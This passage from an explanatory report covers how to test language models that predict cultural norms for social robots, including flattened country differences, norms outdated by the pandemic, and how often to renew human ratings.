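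A model can match each country's answers fairly well and still flatten the differences between countries, because those differences are small compared with the model's other errors. The team erased all the differences between countries from the real human answers and calculated the resulting error. It was only 9% of a typical model's error on the values survey and 2% on the personality test. A developer who chose between models by their overall error could easily pick one that treats all countries alike.

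The test should include questions on which cultures agree, to check whether the model caricatures them. For example, people in cultures A and B might both think it rude for the robot to ignore a visitor completely. If the model predicts that only one group would mind, it is predicting a difference that doesn't exist, and the robot may treat some visitors worse as a result.

### When ratings go out of date

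A system can pass all of these tests and still become rude as customs change. In surveys taken during the COVID-19 pandemic, preferred distances were 54% larger than before, so a robot trained on the older answers would have stood much too close. In a country where people used to want strangers a metre away, the increase would be 54 cm, nearly as much as the gap between the countries with the largest and smallest distances in the 42-country study of 2013.

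It is less clear whether people have gone back to standing closer. They answered the pandemic surveys when they feared infection and were often under official advice to keep apart, so the increase may have been temporary. The Global Study of Everyday Norms collected its answers in 2023 and 2024, but none of its questions concerned distance. It also can't separate the pandemic's effect on other norms from slower changes since the early 2000s. A developer shouldn't assume that distances measured in 2013 or 2020 are right today.

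Language models can't yet bring old ratings up to date. Eriksson and colleagues asked their four models to estimate present-day ratings and those of 20 years earlier, then compared the estimated changes with the real ones. Much of the models' accuracy came from estimating that listening to headphones had become more acceptable. Without the headphone scenarios, three of the models showed no ability to identify which norms had changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with a correlation of 0.35 between estimated and real changes, but it greatly underestimated the size of the changes.

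How often to collect new ratings depends on how fast a norm changes and how precisely the developer can measure it. Even acceptance of crying, which changed most in the Global Study's comparison, rose by less than 0.03 points a year if the change was steady. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between two surveys of 100 people each has a standard error of about 0.2, so differences between yearly surveys would mostly be due to chance. A sudden change in preferred distance is much easier to detect. If individual preferences have a standard deviation of 40 cm, two surveys of 30 people each could detect a shift of 54 cm.

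No study has established how often the ratings should be renewed, but a reasonable plan would be to collect a full new set about every five years and run a short check every year. The check should cover the behaviours that matter most and include some of the original raters, which makes real changes easier to separate from differences between samples. It should also include some new young adults, since the original raters will be getting older. A pandemic or a new technology would justify an immediate extra check. Every yearly check should include questions about robots themselves, because people's expectations of robots may change much faster than their expectations of each other.
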